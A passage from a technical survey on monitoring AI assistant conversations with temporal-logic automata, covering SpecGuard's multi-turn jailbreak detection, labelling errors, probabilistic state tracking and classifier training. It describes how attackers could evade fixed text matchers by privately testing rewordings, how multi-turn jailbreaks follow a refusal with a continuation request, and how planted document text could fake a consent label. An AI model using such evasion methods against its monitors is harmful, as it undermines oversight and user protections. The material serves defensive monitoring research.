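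- several rules can use it, with its supporting evidence attached.

Each step is labelled with separate facts about the user and the assistant instead of "harmful answer given". The user facts include whether the message pursues a harmful objective and whether it asks for practical steps. The assistant facts include whether the reply has substantive content, whether it gives procedural detail and whether it effectively refuses. The same request could lead to a refusal, a general safety explanation or usable instructions, and different combinations of these facts distinguish the three.

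SpecGuard's software also deletes 11 verdict-like labels, such as "response unsafe", before the automata read the trace. Li and colleagues added these labels to 5,000 random traces and found that no verdict changed, which confirms that the filter works. The test doesn't establish that the remaining propositions are free of verdicts, and some are close to being verdicts themselves. For instance, "procedural detail" means procedural or otherwise concrete *harmful* detail, so a labeller that can recognise it has already made much of the safety judgement.

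### SpecGuard's rules and automata

SpecGuard has 15 propositions: six about the user's message, seven about the reply and two about the history. Ten formulas describe forbidden patterns. Four of them have the form F(B), where B is a combination of facts within one turn, and need two states. The other six have the form F(H ∧ X G), which means that H holds at one turn and G at the very next. Their automata need three:

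- from *waiting*, a turn with H leads to *pending*;
- from *pending*, a turn with G leads to *violated*, a turn with H but not G stays in *pending*, and any other turn leads back to *waiting*;
- *violated* is permanent.

Every formula requires the assistant to have given real help, so a harmful request alone never raises an alarm. The formulas for consecutive turns all use the same condition for real help, called Q here. Q holds when the reply has substantive content, includes at least one kind of specific detail, and does not effectively refuse.

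Suppose a user states a harmful aim and the assistant refuses. In the next turn the user simply asks it to carry on, and it gives detailed help. Two of the rules detect this.

| Turn | Main propositions | Rule "objective, then continuation with Q" | Rule "refusal, then renewed request with Q" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | harmful objective, effective refusal | pending | pending |
| 2 | continuation, substantive content, procedural detail | **violated** | **violated** |

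If the user inserts an unrelated question between the two turns, both automata return to their waiting states. SpecGuard then depends on its two history propositions. One is true when the active context concerns a harmful objective, and the other when an earlier turn established that objective. The labeller updates both. To prevent false links between unrelated topics, it connects a vague follow-up to an earlier objective only if that objective is still active and belongs to the same family of risks. But relying on these propositions means that the labeller handles much of the long-range memory, which the proofs don't cover. Automata could handle more of it if each family of risks had its own proposition.

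When SpecGuard checks a buffered reply, the labeller and the automata work on a provisional copy of the monitor's state. The system saves the copy if it releases the reply and discards it otherwise. The discarded step includes the user's message, so the company has to decide how to record a blocked turn. If nothing replaces that step, the next turn starts without a record of the request.

Each alarm comes with a *witness*, a record of the broken rule, the turns involved, the propositions that matched and the passages of text behind them. It also contains short codes computed from the rule and the trace, so that any later alteration can be detected. A checker can repeat the decision from this record. Among the 5,000 random traces, 995 raised alarms, and all 1,652 of their witnesses replayed correctly. These traces were random combinations of propositions rather than real conversations, so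 the test checked the automata and the record-keeping but not the labels.

### How well SpecGuard detects jailbreaks

Li and colleagues tested SpecGuard on 10,075 recorded dialogues from the Chinese and English versions of SafeDialBench and from SafeMTData. They fixed the propositions, matchers and rules beforehand and used them on all three sets. For comparison, they ran four open guard models, which are language models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. Each cell below gives the share of violating dialogues that the system detected, followed by the share of non-violating dialogues that it wrongly flagged.

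| System | SafeDialBench, Chinese | SafeDialBench, English | SafeMTData |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma-2B | 8.7% / 0.7% | 9.5% / 0.2% | 13.5% / 1.7% |
| BingoGuard-8B | 22.4% / 1.2% | 15.9% / 1.8% | 5.6% / 7.6% |
| WildGuard-7B | 29.2% / 1.2% | 48.8% / 0.9% | 53.9% / 2.2% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 62.7% / 3.0% | 47.5% / 1.8% | 58.3% / 6.5% |
| SpecGuard | 98.4% / 2.8% | 96.9% / 10.7% | 90.7% / 3.6% |

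SpecGuard detected far more than any of the guard models, but the test conditions favoured it. The guard models classified each turn separately, without the context that makes a multi-turn jailbreak recognisable, and a dialogue counted as flagged if any of its turns was flagged. SafeDream, a learned detector that carries information from turn to turn, comes much closer to SpecGuard. The F1 scores in SafeDream's own paper are 0.901 on SafeDialBench and 0.904 on SafeMTData, compared with 0.962 and 0.939 for SpecGuard. Li and colleagues caution that SafeDream's scores come from a different test procedure.

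Thresholds also account for part of the gap. The guard models ran with their standard settings, and ShieldGemma's threshold is very high, so it raises few alarms. The *AUC* does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a system gives a randomly chosen violating dialogue a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. On the English set, ShieldGemma has an AUC of 0.901 and SpecGuard 0.943. With a lower threshold, ShieldGemma could have detected many more violations, but it would also have raised more false alarms.

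SafeMTData counts every complete attack attempt as positive, even if the assistant's final reply was a refusal. A guard model that looks for unsafe replies could therefore be marked wrong for correctly classifying a refusal as safe.

The six rules about consecutive turns helped mainly on the two English-language sets. With only the four single-turn rules, SpecGuard reached an F1 of 0.975 on the Chinese set, 0.899 on the English set and 0.877 on SafeMTData. Adding the other six raised these figures to 0.981, 0.942 and 0.939. On the two English-language sets together, the six rules found 356 more violating dialogues and wrongly flagged 19 more safe ones. On the Chinese set, the automata added little to what the labels and single-turn rules already achieved. History may still have mattered there, because one of the single-turn rules uses a history proposition.

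More than half of the dialogues in these benchmarks are violations, whereas they would be rare in a public service. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is a successful jailbreak. At the rates for the English set, 100,000 conversations would produce about 97 correct alarms and 10,700 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be correct. Even at the Chinese set's lower false-alarm rate, only about 3% of alarms would be correct. Blocking every flagged reply would annoy many ordinary users, and having a person review each one would be expensive.

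### What fixed text matchers gain and lose

SpecGuard assigns labels using text matchers rather than a neural network. Its first 52 matchers look for words, phrases and structures such as numbered lists, code blocks or quantities with units, and each match produces a piece of evidence. Six further matchers connect these pieces, for example by linking a vague follow-up to the earlier request it refers to. Fixed conditions then determine which propositions are true. SpecGuard labels a reply as detailed assistance only if it finds an affirmed request for practical help, evidence about the risky subject, evidence of a procedure and a specific parameter or piece of code, and no effective refusal.

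The main advantage of the matchers is that they always give the same dialogue the same labels, so a live run and a later audit are guaranteed to agree. A language model that samples its answers can't provide this guarantee. An auditor can also trace each label to a passage of text. The matchers need little computation. On an ordinary Apple M4 processor, four parallel processes handled 17,913 turns in 247 seconds, which is about 14 milliseconds per turn overall, or roughly 55 milliseconds of work by one process.

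A matcher recognises particular wordings, so it can miss the same meaning expressed in words no one anticipated. Li and colleagues point out that propositions based on scattered surface cues become unstable under paraphrase. Combining several cues makes a false alarm less likely, but it also gives an unexpected phrase more chances to make the match fail. The matchers have pattern sets for Chinese and English, so a conversation in Turkish would probably go largely unlabelled.

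Jailbreakers also choose their words to avoid detection. Li and colleagues assume an attacker who adapts to the assistant's replies, but the recorded attacks in their benchmarks targeted other systems and could not adapt to SpecGuard. Someone with a copy of the matchers could privately test phrasings until nothing matched. Every rule requires evidence from the assistant's reply, which gives some protection because the attacker has less control over that wording. A neural labeller would handle ordinary paraphrase better, though attackers can search for its weak points too.

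The reported results don't show how serious the problem is. Li and colleagues measure the accuracy of whole verdicts, not of each proposition, and they don't repeat the tests with reworded dialogues. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, find a similar gap in automated fact-checking, where most systems give a verdict without recording which document decided it or whether the same claim, reworded, would have received the same verdict. SpecGuard's witnesses provide the first kind of record but not the second. An easy test would be to reword dialogues whose correct labels are known and count how often each proposition's label changes.

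### Past-time rules and probabilistic rules

SpecGuard's formulas connect only neighbouring turns, so they could express the consent rule only with a history proposition such as "consent is in force". TemporalGuard, by Cohen, Havelund, Omer and Peled (2026), is based on past-time temporal logic. According to *CaMeLoT*, it enforces temporal constraints on a conversation up to the present point, and its designers also address how to ground formulas in natural language. Past-time logic suits conversations because a formula can make sharing at turn 400 depend on a withdrawal of consent at turn 3 without the labeller keeping track of the withdrawal.

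Other guardrails use logic that doesn't involve time. Kang and Li's R²-Guard (2025) applies probabilistic logical reasoning to the safety categories of a single input. Keeping the probabilities preserves evidence that would be lost if each one were first reduced to a yes-or-no label. Suppose a message has a 40% chance of falling into one forbidden category and a 50% chance of falling into another, and either would make it unsafe. If the two are independent, the message is unsafe with probability 1 − 0.6 × 0.5, or 70%. With a threshold of 0.6 for each category, both labels would be "no" and the message would pass.

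R²-Guard keeps no state between messages, which is a serious handicap against multi-turn attacks. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which it had a detection rate of 60.7% on SafeDialBench, with 16.9% false alarms, and 54.3% on SafeMTData, with 13.7% false alarms. SpecGuard averaged 97.6% detection and 6.7% false alarms over the two versions of SafeDialBench, though again under a different test procedure. SpecGuard does keep state between messages, but it reduces each piece of evidence to yes or no before its automata read it.

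## How labelling errors pass through the automaton

The automaton processes true and false labels the same way, so a false label puts it in the state that would be correct if the label were true. The harm depends mainly on how long the automaton stays in that state.

### Four mistakes about consent

The consent automaton is in state Y while consent is in force and in state N otherwise. The labeller can put the automaton in the wrong state in four ways.

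| Mistake | Automaton | Truth | Effect | What ends the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed withdrawal | Y | N | unlawful shares pass | the labeller detects a later withdrawal, or the customer consents again |
| False consent | Y | N | unlawful shares pass | the labeller detects a later withdrawal, or the customer really consents |
| False withdrawal | N | Y | lawful shares count as breaches | the labeller detects a later consent, or the customer really withdraws |
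| Missed consent | N | Y | lawful shares count as breaches | the labeller detects a later consent, or the customer withdraws |

A false consent and a missed withdrawal both leave the automaton in Y, but a false consent is harder to correct. A customer who never consented has nothing to withdraw, so the conversation may never contain a message that returns the automaton to N. After a missed withdrawal, the customer may notice that the sharing continues and complain, and the labeller can then detect the withdrawal from the complaint.

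A false withdrawal also makes the restart after a violation unsafe. Restarting in N was safe because the automaton reached V, the "violated" state, only when no consent was in force. After a false withdrawal, a lawful share sends the automaton to V, and the restart puts it back in N. Each later lawful share raises another false alarm until the labeller detects a new consent.

Some wrong labels do no harm, such as a false withdrawal in N or a false consent in Y. Errors can do more harm under other rules. Under the "consent once" reading, for example, the monitor reports "satisfied" at the first consent and stops checking, so a single false consent permits every later share.

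### Small error rates in long conversations

Suppose a customer never consents, and the labeller wrongly labels 1% of turns as consent. If the errors are independent across turns, the chance that the automaton wrongly permits sharing at some point within 100 turns is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The table gives the same calculation for other error rates and conversation lengths.

| False consents per turn | 10 turns | 100 turns | 1,000 turns |
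|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 10% |

To keep the risk at 1% over 100 turns, the labeller can make at most about one such error in 10,000 turns. If it makes no errors on *n* randomly chosen messages, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/*n*. The company would therefore need to test it on about 30,000 messages without consent and find no false reports.

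Independence between errors is a strong assumption, because a labeller that mislabels a customer's favourite phrase once will probably mislabel it every time. Errors therefore cluster in a few conversations. In the extreme case, an average error rate of 1% could mean that all the errors fall in 1% of conversations, where every turn is mislabelled. Only 1% of customers would then be at risk.

The *union bound* holds however the errors cluster. If εᵢ is the probability that the valuation at step *i* is wrong, then

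**P(at least one wrong valuation in *n* steps) ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ**

With a labelling error rate of 0.1% per step, the bound for 100 steps is 10%, close to the figure for independent errors. At 1% per step, the bound is 100%, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed it.

The bound lets us apply the soundness theorem of Alamdari and colleagues (Theorem 4.1), which assumes perfect labels, to a labeller that sometimes errs. If code reads *s* exactly and the labeller gets *c* and *w* each wrong in 0.01% of steps, at most 2% of 100-step conversations contain a labelling error. The theorem applies to the other 98% or more. The true share of sound verdicts may be higher, because the bound also counts harmless errors.

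Rewriting the rule can reduce the number of steps at which an error matters. *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) does this for *reward machines*, automata that track a task and reward a learning agent as it progresses. If an agent has to unlock a drawer before opening it, the automaton requires the unlocking first, so a false report of "drawer open" cannot complete the task early.

A company could similarly count a consent only if the assistant's previous message asked for one. If that request comes from a fixed template, code can recognise it exactly. If the assistant asks twice in 100 turns, only two turns can produce a harmful false consent, and at an error rate of 1% the risk of at least one falls from 63% to about 2%. However, the monitor would ignore any consent that a customer volunteers. The error rate may also be higher on replies to these requests, because "I suppose so"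 is harder to interpret than a question about opening hours.

### A probability for each state

A yes-or-no label discards the classifier's doubt before the automaton can use it. The monitor can instead keep a *belief over states*, a probability for each state of the automaton, and update it at every step. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, give the update, which in the notation used here is

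**b′(q′) = Σ b(q) · P(A), summed over all q and A with δ(q, A) = q′**

Here b(q) is the old probability of state q, P(A) is the probability that valuation A is the true one, and δ is the transition table. The new probability of a state is the sum of the probabilities of every way of reaching it.

Suppose consent is in force, the next two messages each have a 0.3 probability of being a withdrawal and zero probability of being a consent, and the assistant then shares the data.

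| After | Y | N | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| the start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| the first message | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| the second message | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0 |
| the share | 0.49 | 0 | 0.51 |

The first message moves 30% of the belief from Y to N, and the second moves 30% of what remains in Y, so consent is now slightly more likely than not to have lapsed. With a threshold of 0.5, the labeller would detect no withdrawal in either message, and the automaton would stay in Y. The lower threshold of about 0.05, derived earlier from how harmful each kind of mistake is, would have detected a withdrawal at the first message, but it would also have treated scores of 0.06 and 0.95 alike.

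Because the automaton never leaves V, the increase in the probability of V at a step is the probability that the first breach happened at that step. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) has a similar result for rewards. Under one of its assumptions, the expected reward at a step depends only on how the belief in the terminal states changes.

The update takes at most 24 multiplications for the consent automaton, one for each pair of state and valuation, whereas a plain DFA needs one table lookup. The update uses only sums and products, so it is also useful for training the classifier.

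The update needs a probability for each whole valuation, but most classifiers score propositions separately. Multiplying the scores is correct only if the propositions are independent within a step, which *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies in Environments with Partially Known Semantics* (2022) explicitly assumes. This assumption is a poor fit for consent. If a reply is clearly either a consent or a withdrawal but the classifier can't tell which, it may score each at 0.5. Multiplying then assigns a probability of 0.25 to "both" and 0.25 to "neither", when both probabilities should be near zero.

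### Two scores for one remark

The figure of 0.51 is right only if the two messages are independent chances to withdraw. Suppose the customer first writes "I'm not sure I like all this sharing" and then "as I said, I'm not sure about it". The second message repeats the first, so both scores reflect the same doubt about whether that remark was a withdrawal. If it was, consent lapsed at the first message, and if it wasn't, repeating it changed nothing. The probability that consent has lapsed should therefore stay at 0.3. In general, when two messages each score 0.3, the probability that at least one is a withdrawal can be anywhere from 0.3, as in this example, to 0.6, the union bound.

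Li and colleagues show that this problem can get worse over time. In their example, a robot must dig up gold and take it to a depot, but can't reliably tell gold from iron pyrite. One cell contains pyrite, but the robot's model gives it a 60% chance of being gold. With a threshold of 0.5, the first dig is labelled "gold". If the robot instead tracks the probability that it has found gold and treats each dig as independent, its belief starts at a reasonable 60%. After five digs in the same cell, the belief rises to 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%, even though the later digs provide no new information.

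Their alternative trains a network to estimate the automaton's state directly from the whole history. They class only this one of their three methods as consistent when an agent sees only part of its surroundings. For the consent rule, though, the network would have to judge whether consent is in force, which is the temporal reasoning the automaton was supposed to handle. A smaller change would be for the labeller to recognise when a message repeats an earlier remark and score each remark only once.

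Parac and colleagues take another approach and treat each label as evidence that may be wrong. They measure how often the labeller detects a true proposition and how often it reports a false one, and combine these rates with a prior probability for each valuation. Suppose a labeller detects 90% of withdrawals and falsely reports one in 1% of other messages, and one message in 500 is a withdrawal. When it reports a withdrawal, the probability that the report is correct is

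0.002 × 0.9 / (0.002 × 0.9 + 0.998 × 0.01) ≈ 0.15

A report therefore moves only 15% of the belief from Y to N. Getting no report is also evidence, but it is weak. After 100 messages without a report, there is still about a 2% chance that the customer has withdrawn.

These figures are only as accurate as the error rates used to compute them. Parac and colleagues estimate the labeller's error rates from examples with known labels and have a language model write the prior. Their update also treats errors at different steps as independent given the true valuations, so it counts two misreadings of the same phrase as two independent pieces of evidence.

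### Filling gaps with a model of the system

Sometimes the monitor has no label for a message, for instance because the labeller was offline or the company skipped the message to save computing time. *Runtime Verification with State Estimation* (Stoller, Bartocci and colleagues, 2011) presents a method for such gaps. The method represents the monitored system as a *hidden Markov model*, in which the system moves at random between states that no one can observe directly, and each state produces visible events with certain probabilities.

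The algorithm tracks the joint probability of each pair of system state and automaton state. When an event is visible, the automaton moves as usual, and the algorithm uses the event to update its estimate of the system's state. During a gap, the model supplies probabilities for the missing event, and the algorithm uses them to spread probability across the automaton's states. If the gap's length is unknown, the algorithm averages over possible lengths.

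They tested this on simulated software for a Mars rover, using the rule that every command must eventually succeed without failing first. In their illustrative model, the system moves from dispatching a command to reporting its outcome with probability 0.93, and reports success in that state with probability 0.97. If the event after a dispatch is missing, the probability that it was a success is 0.93 × 0.97, or about 90%. The method's estimates of the probability that the rule held were much more accurate than those of a monitor that ignored the gaps.

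The result depends on the model of the system, which usually comes from complete past traces. The model need not be exact, but *Runtime Monitoring for Markov Decision Processes* (2021) points out that such methods do not give a conservative estimate of risk, so the true risk may be higher. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (2025) also objects that a run's probability of satisfying a rule is defined only if the system comes from a known distribution of possible systems, which is a strange assumption for an engineered system.

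Stoller and colleagues also assume that the events the monitor sees are correct. Where there is no gap, those events fully determine the automaton's state, so the method handles missing labels but not wrong ones. A company could discard every label with a middling score and treat the step as a gap. It would then need a statistical model of how its customers behave, and labels that the classifier got wrong with high confidence would still reach the automaton.

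Computing time was an early obstacle. *Monitoring with uncertainty* (Bartocci and Grosu, 2013) reports that the original algorithm often added more than ten times the overhead of monitoring the events. Later versions look up precomputed results in a table, or follow a random sample of possible states instead of all of them. The original algorithm's overhead would probably matter little compared with the time a language model call takes.

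Monitors can also represent uncertainty without probabilities. *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* (2026) describes work that makes imperfect information explicit for each proposition, and an algorithm that determines whether a monitor can soundly check a given LTL formula when some events are lost. For the consent rule, the labeller could output "unclear", and the monitor could then track every state that remains possible. After an unclear message in state Y, the possible states are Y and N, so a share would count as a possible breach. This method needs no error rates, but it is sound only if the labeller outputs "unclear" whenever it would otherwise be wrong.

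### Guarantees from past conversations

Conformal prediction, which ConformalNL2LTL applies to translation, can also provide guarantees at run time. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2023) uses it to predict whether systems such as an F-16 aircraft and a self-driving car will violate rules. The rules are written in signal temporal logic, which describes measured quantities over time and gives each run a margin, a number that is positive if the run satisfies the rule.

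A neural network predicts the rest of the run, and the monitor computes a predicted margin from that prediction. Lindemann and colleagues check how reliable this margin is by comparing predicted and actual margins on *k* past runs. They sort the overestimates from smallest to largest and take the one at position ⌈(*k* + 1)(1 − δ)⌉, where δ is the acceptable failure rate and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 runs and a δ of 5%, this is the 95th overestimate. If the predicted margin for a new run is larger than that value, the rule will hold with at least 95% confidence.

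The guarantee holds for a network of any quality and a distribution of any shape, provided that the past runs are independent and come from the same distribution as the new one, and that the rule has a time limit. The "always" in the consent rule has no time limit, so a company would have to fix a maximum conversation length. The method also treats the observed part of the run as correct and quantifies only uncertainty about the future.

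The company can, however, apply the same calculation to the labeller. For each of 99 past conversations that contain a withdrawal, it records the lowest score the classifier gave to any real withdrawal. It then sets the threshold at the fifth-lowest of these 99 scores. With at least 95% probability, every withdrawal in the next such conversation will score at or above the threshold. Because the calculation treats a whole conversation as one case, this guarantee holds however the errors within a conversation are related. A guarantee of 99.9% would require at least 999 conversations with withdrawals, and the threshold might have to be so low that the classifier often reports withdrawals that did not happen.

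The 95% is an average over all customers, called *marginal coverage*. If 90% of customers write in English and the threshold works for 99% of them, it could work for only 59% of the others and the average would still be 95%. Separate thresholds for each language would fix this imbalance between languages, but each would need its own set of past conversations.

### Confidence that the theorem applies

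A proof that relies on assumptions can be combined with estimates of whether those assumptions hold. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) verify a system under explicit assumptions, then run a separate monitor for each assumption to estimate the probability that it holds. If safety requires all the assumptions to hold, the simplest way to combine the estimates is to multiply them.

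The soundness theorem assumes perfect labels. In the consent example, one monitor could estimate the probability that all consent labels so far are correct, and another could do the same for withdrawals. Multiplying estimates of 0.95 and 0.9 gives a combined estimate of about 0.86. Correct labels guarantee a correct verdict, so if the combined estimate never exceeds the probability that the labels are correct, it also never exceeds the probability that the verdict is correct.

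It is difficult to ensure that the combined estimate is not too high. Ruchkin and colleagues prove bounds for two assumptions. The bounds hold if each monitor is calibrated to within a known error, the assumptions are independent given the combined confidence, and each monitor's output contains everything the combined figure could reveal about its assumption. Even with perfectly calibrated monitors, a combined confidence of *x* guarantees a probability of only *x*², so 0.9 guarantees 0.81 and 0.5 guarantees 0.25.

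In practice the product did better than these bounds suggest. Ruchkin and colleagues measured the average gap between a monitor's confidence and the frequency of safe outcomes. For a simulated car climbing a hill, the gaps were 0.285 and 0.241 for the separate monitors and 0.129 for their product. For an underwater vehicle following a pipeline, they were 0.111 and 0.239 for the separate monitors and 0.107 for the product. These tests involved physical motion and sensor noise, and labelling a conversation may produce very different errors.

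### Unfamiliar and hostile messages

Error rates, calibration and conformal thresholds apply only to the kind of messages on which the company measured them. A labeller tested on typed English may start to receive voice transcripts, or a new product may give "opt in" a different meaning. If the labeller's rate of false consents rises from 0.1% to 2%, the risk of at least one false consent over 100 turns rises from about 10% to 87%, again assuming independence.

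The classifier's scores may not reveal that its inputs have changed. In *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and then showed it 10,000 pictures of clothing. The network assigned around 4,000 of them to some digit with a probability between 0.95 and 1. A belief over the automaton's states would not have helped, because it depends on the same probabilities.

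Software can try to detect unfamiliar inputs instead. Cheng and colleagues describe a technique that divides the network's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities, which makes extreme values less common. With a constant of 3, rejecting every input whose highest probability was below 0.6 removed a large share of the clothing pictures while the network still performed well on digits. Another technique records which neurons were active on the training data and flags any input that produces a new pattern. Both techniques look for unusual inputs, so they can miss an ordinary-looking message that receives the wrong label.

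The guarantees concern messages drawn at random, but an attacker chooses messages that the labeller gets wrong. Suppose a labeller misses a harmful request in one of every 1,000 rewordings. Someone who can test 5,000 independent rewordings in private has a probability of 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99%, of finding one that works. If the labeller always gives the same text the same label, that wording will then work every time, yet the company could still report an error rate of 0.1% because the average on ordinary traffic may barely change.

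For the consent rule, the more likely danger is planted text. A document that the assistant reads might contain the sentence "the customer agrees to all data sharing". The labeller should therefore set *c* only from the customer's own messages, excluding any text the customer pasted or forwarded. This blocks one route to a false consent label without relying on the classifier to recognise planted text.

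### Returning to the correct state

Cheng and colleagues note that a monitor for perception can't compare its labels with the truth while the system runs, so it has to detect errors indirectly. A monitor can also limit how long an error's effects last. Alamdari and colleagues restart their monitor after each violation, partly so that one false alarm doesn't leave the rule permanently violated. But a false consent label doesn't trigger this restart, because the automaton detects no violation.

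An expiry date works in that case. Suppose consent lapses after 20 turns and the classifier falsely detects consent in 1% of turns. Sharing is then wrongly permitted at turn 100 only if a false detection occurred in the last 20 turns. The probability of this is about 18%, compared with 63% without an expiry. The chance that sharing is wrongly permitted at some point in the 100 turns is still 63%, but each error permits it for at most 20 turns. Customers have to renew their consent more often. The expiry changes the rule, so it belongs in the formula.

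Outside records can correct the state without bothering the customer. Bartocci and Grosu use *peek events*, low-overhead observations of part of a program's state, to narrow down the automaton's possible states after a gap. Similarly, the system here would read the consent field in the company's customer database before each share. This helps only if the field has a separate source, such as a settings page. If the same labeller fills it in, the field will contain the same error.

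A second labeller can catch the first one's errors if it fails on different messages. Suppose each labeller reports a false consent in 1% of turns and the monitor requires both to agree. If their errors are independent, they coincide in only 0.01% of turns, and the risk of at least one false consent in 100 turns falls from 63% to 1%. If the second labeller repeats half of the first one's errors, they coincide in 0.5% of turns and the risk is still 39%. Two language models trained on similar text may well misread the same sarcastic remark, so the company has to measure how often both are wrong on the same message. For withdrawals, a report from either labeller should be enough, because missing a withdrawal is more serious than reporting a false one.

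The most reliable repair is to ask the customer. Before sharing data, the assistant can show a button that states exactly which data it will send and to whom. Code can read a click without error, so if only the button can set *c*, the labeller can no longer produce a false consent. The labeller still has to detect withdrawals in the customer's own words, but the company can set the threshold for detecting them very low, because after a false withdrawal the customer only has to click again.

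## Training the classifier through the automaton

A classifier needs examples to learn to spot messages that withdraw consent, but such messages are rare. A company may more easily have records, such as audits, that establish whether a whole session broke the rule but don't mark the messages responsible. If the company knows the rule, it can use the rule's automaton to train the classifier on these session labels.

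*Time to Reason* (Andreoni, Buliga and colleagues, 2026) calls this task *weakly supervised symbol grounding*. Its example is a factory where each image shows cutting, welding, inspecting or packaging, and the rule forbids packaging before inspection. The individual images are not labelled. If the network misclassifies some of them and a non-compliant sequence therefore seems compliant, the conflict with the sequence's label produces a large error, which training uses to correct the network.

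### From a session label to a gradient

Neural networks learn by *gradient descent*: software computes how a small change in each weight would affect the *loss*, a number that measures the error, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. An ordinary DFA blocks this calculation. A slight rise in the probability of consent changes nothing until it crosses the threshold, and then the verdict flips. The belief over states, introduced above for uncertain labels, changes smoothly, so it can take the DFA's place during training:

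1. The network reads each message and outputs a probability for each proposition.
2. The software updates the probability of each automaton state, step by step, using only sums and products.
3. After the last step, it adds up the probabilities of the accepting states. The total, P, is the probability that the session complied.
4. The loss is −ln P if the session's label is "complied" and −ln(1 − P) if it is "breach". The gradient passes back through the sums and products to the network's weights, while the automaton's transition table stays fixed.

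Suppose a session has two steps. In the first, the customer writes "sure, that's fine", and the half-trained classifier gives *c* a probability of only 0.3. In the second, the customer asks about an invoice, the classifier gives *c* a probability of 0.1, and the assistant shares the data in its reply. Code determines *s* exactly, and *w* has probability zero throughout to keep the example small.

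| After | N (no consent) | Y (consent in force) | V (violated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| the start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| the first step | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| the second step | 0 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

The auditor has labelled this session "complied". P is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37, so the loss is about 0.99. Raising either score for *c* would reduce it. P rises 0.9 times as fast as the first score and 0.7 times as fast as the second, so the first message gets the larger correction. A small training step might raise the scores to about 0.42 and 0.19, and P to 0.53. The step works by changing the network's weights, so the scores of similar messages change too.

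The gradient raises the consent scores of both messages, because the label shows only that at least one of them gave consent. This is correct for "sure, that's fine" but wrong for the invoice question. Training on other sessions has to correct the error. If a similar invoice question comes before a share in a session labelled "breach" and there were no withdrawals, none of the messages up to the share can have given consent, so the gradient lowers the question's score.

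If the assistant shares nothing in a session, the session complies no matter what the customer wrote. P is then 1, the loss is zero, and the classifier learns nothing. Even if a company has a million audited sessions, the classifier can learn only from those in which the assistant shared something.

### Probabilities and degrees of truth

Manginas, Paliouras and De Raedt (2024) use this probabilistic method in *NeSyA*. They prove that, if propositions and steps are treated as independent, the computed probability of each state equals the total probability of all sequences of valuations that lead to it. Their system, also called NeSyA, avoids listing the valuations by compiling each guard into a small arithmetic circuit once, before training. For example, the guard c ∨ ¬w, which keeps consent in force when the assistant shares, becomes *c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *w*), where *c* and *w* are now probabilities.

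An earlier system by Umili, Capobianco and De Giacomo, from *Grounding LTLf Specifications in Image Sequences* (2023), also runs an automaton over the network's outputs but combines them with *fuzzy logic*. Later papers call it FuzzyA. Fuzzy logic treats a value between 0 and 1 as a degree of truth, and there are several ways to define "and" and "or" for such values. Andreoni and colleagues compared three:

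| Version | a and b | a or b | Gradient during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | the smaller value | the larger value | reaches one observation in the whole sequence |
| Product | ab | a + b − ab | reaches almost every step |
| Łukasiewicz | a + b − 1, or 0 if that is negative | a + b, or 1 if that is larger | often zero |

Under the Łukasiewicz version (the last entry), an "always" over ten steps has a gradient only if the ten values average more than 0.9. Only about one in 3.6 million of the possible combinations meets this condition, and an untrained network is unlikely to produce one because its outputs are mostly middling.

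The product version uses the formulas for independent probabilities, but it treats every appearance of a proposition as a separate event. If *c* has the value 0.5, "c or not c" comes to 0.75, although its probability is 1. Two ways of writing the same rule can therefore receive different values. In ordinary logic, ¬s W c is equivalent to (¬s U c) ∨ G ¬s. On a two-step trace where every proposition has the value 0.5, a step-by-step definition of weak until gives 0.69, the exact probability, and the equivalent formula gives 0.72. Andreoni and colleagues therefore define weak until separately for the product and Łukasiewicz versions. In the Gödel version, the usual equivalences hold.

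### Accuracy and speed on long sequences

Manginas and colleagues compared NeSyA with FuzzyA on artificial driving scenes. Pairs of emojis, with random noise added, represented facts such as "the driver is tired" and "the road is blocked". One rule prohibited the car from going fast in the step after either of these facts was true. They trained each system on 100 sequences that satisfied the rule and 100 that broke it. The table gives results for the hardest of three rules, which has six states and five propositions.

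| Images per sequence | NeSyA accuracy | FuzzyA accuracy | NeSyA training time | FuzzyA training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 78% | 2.3 minutes | 29.9 minutes |
| 20 | 99% | 70% | 3.0 minutes | 57.7 minutes |
| 30 | 97% | 50% | 3.8 minutes | 86.6 minutes |

Half the test sequences satisfied the rule, so at 30 images FuzzyA did no better than guessing. Manginas and colleagues attribute NeSyA's higher accuracy to probabilistic reasoning, but a later comparison by Andreoni and colleagues makes that doubtful. They used a reimplementation of FuzzyA with a different training loss and a different way of normalising the state values, and it was as accurate as NeSyA on most tasks. The original FuzzyA code again fell far behind. The new FuzzyA was also faster than NeSyA, whereas the original had been slower. Much of the original gap therefore probably came from the code and the training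 set-up.

Their tests used sequences of up to 200 steps, with three images of handwritten digits per step, and gave the systems only the label of the whole sequence. They also tested their own system, ∂LTLf, which applies product fuzzy logic directly to the formula and builds no automaton. For 200-step sequences, the table shows the share of single images each system recognised correctly and the time its logical part took per pass through the training data.

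| System | 4 kinds of image | Time | 8 kinds of image | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∂LTLf | 97.7% | 0.008 s | 95.6% | 1.57 s |
| FuzzyA, reimplemented | 97.8% | 3.69 s | 92.2% | 23.84 s |
| NeSyA | 97.8% | 5.89 s | 95.0% | 32.58 s |

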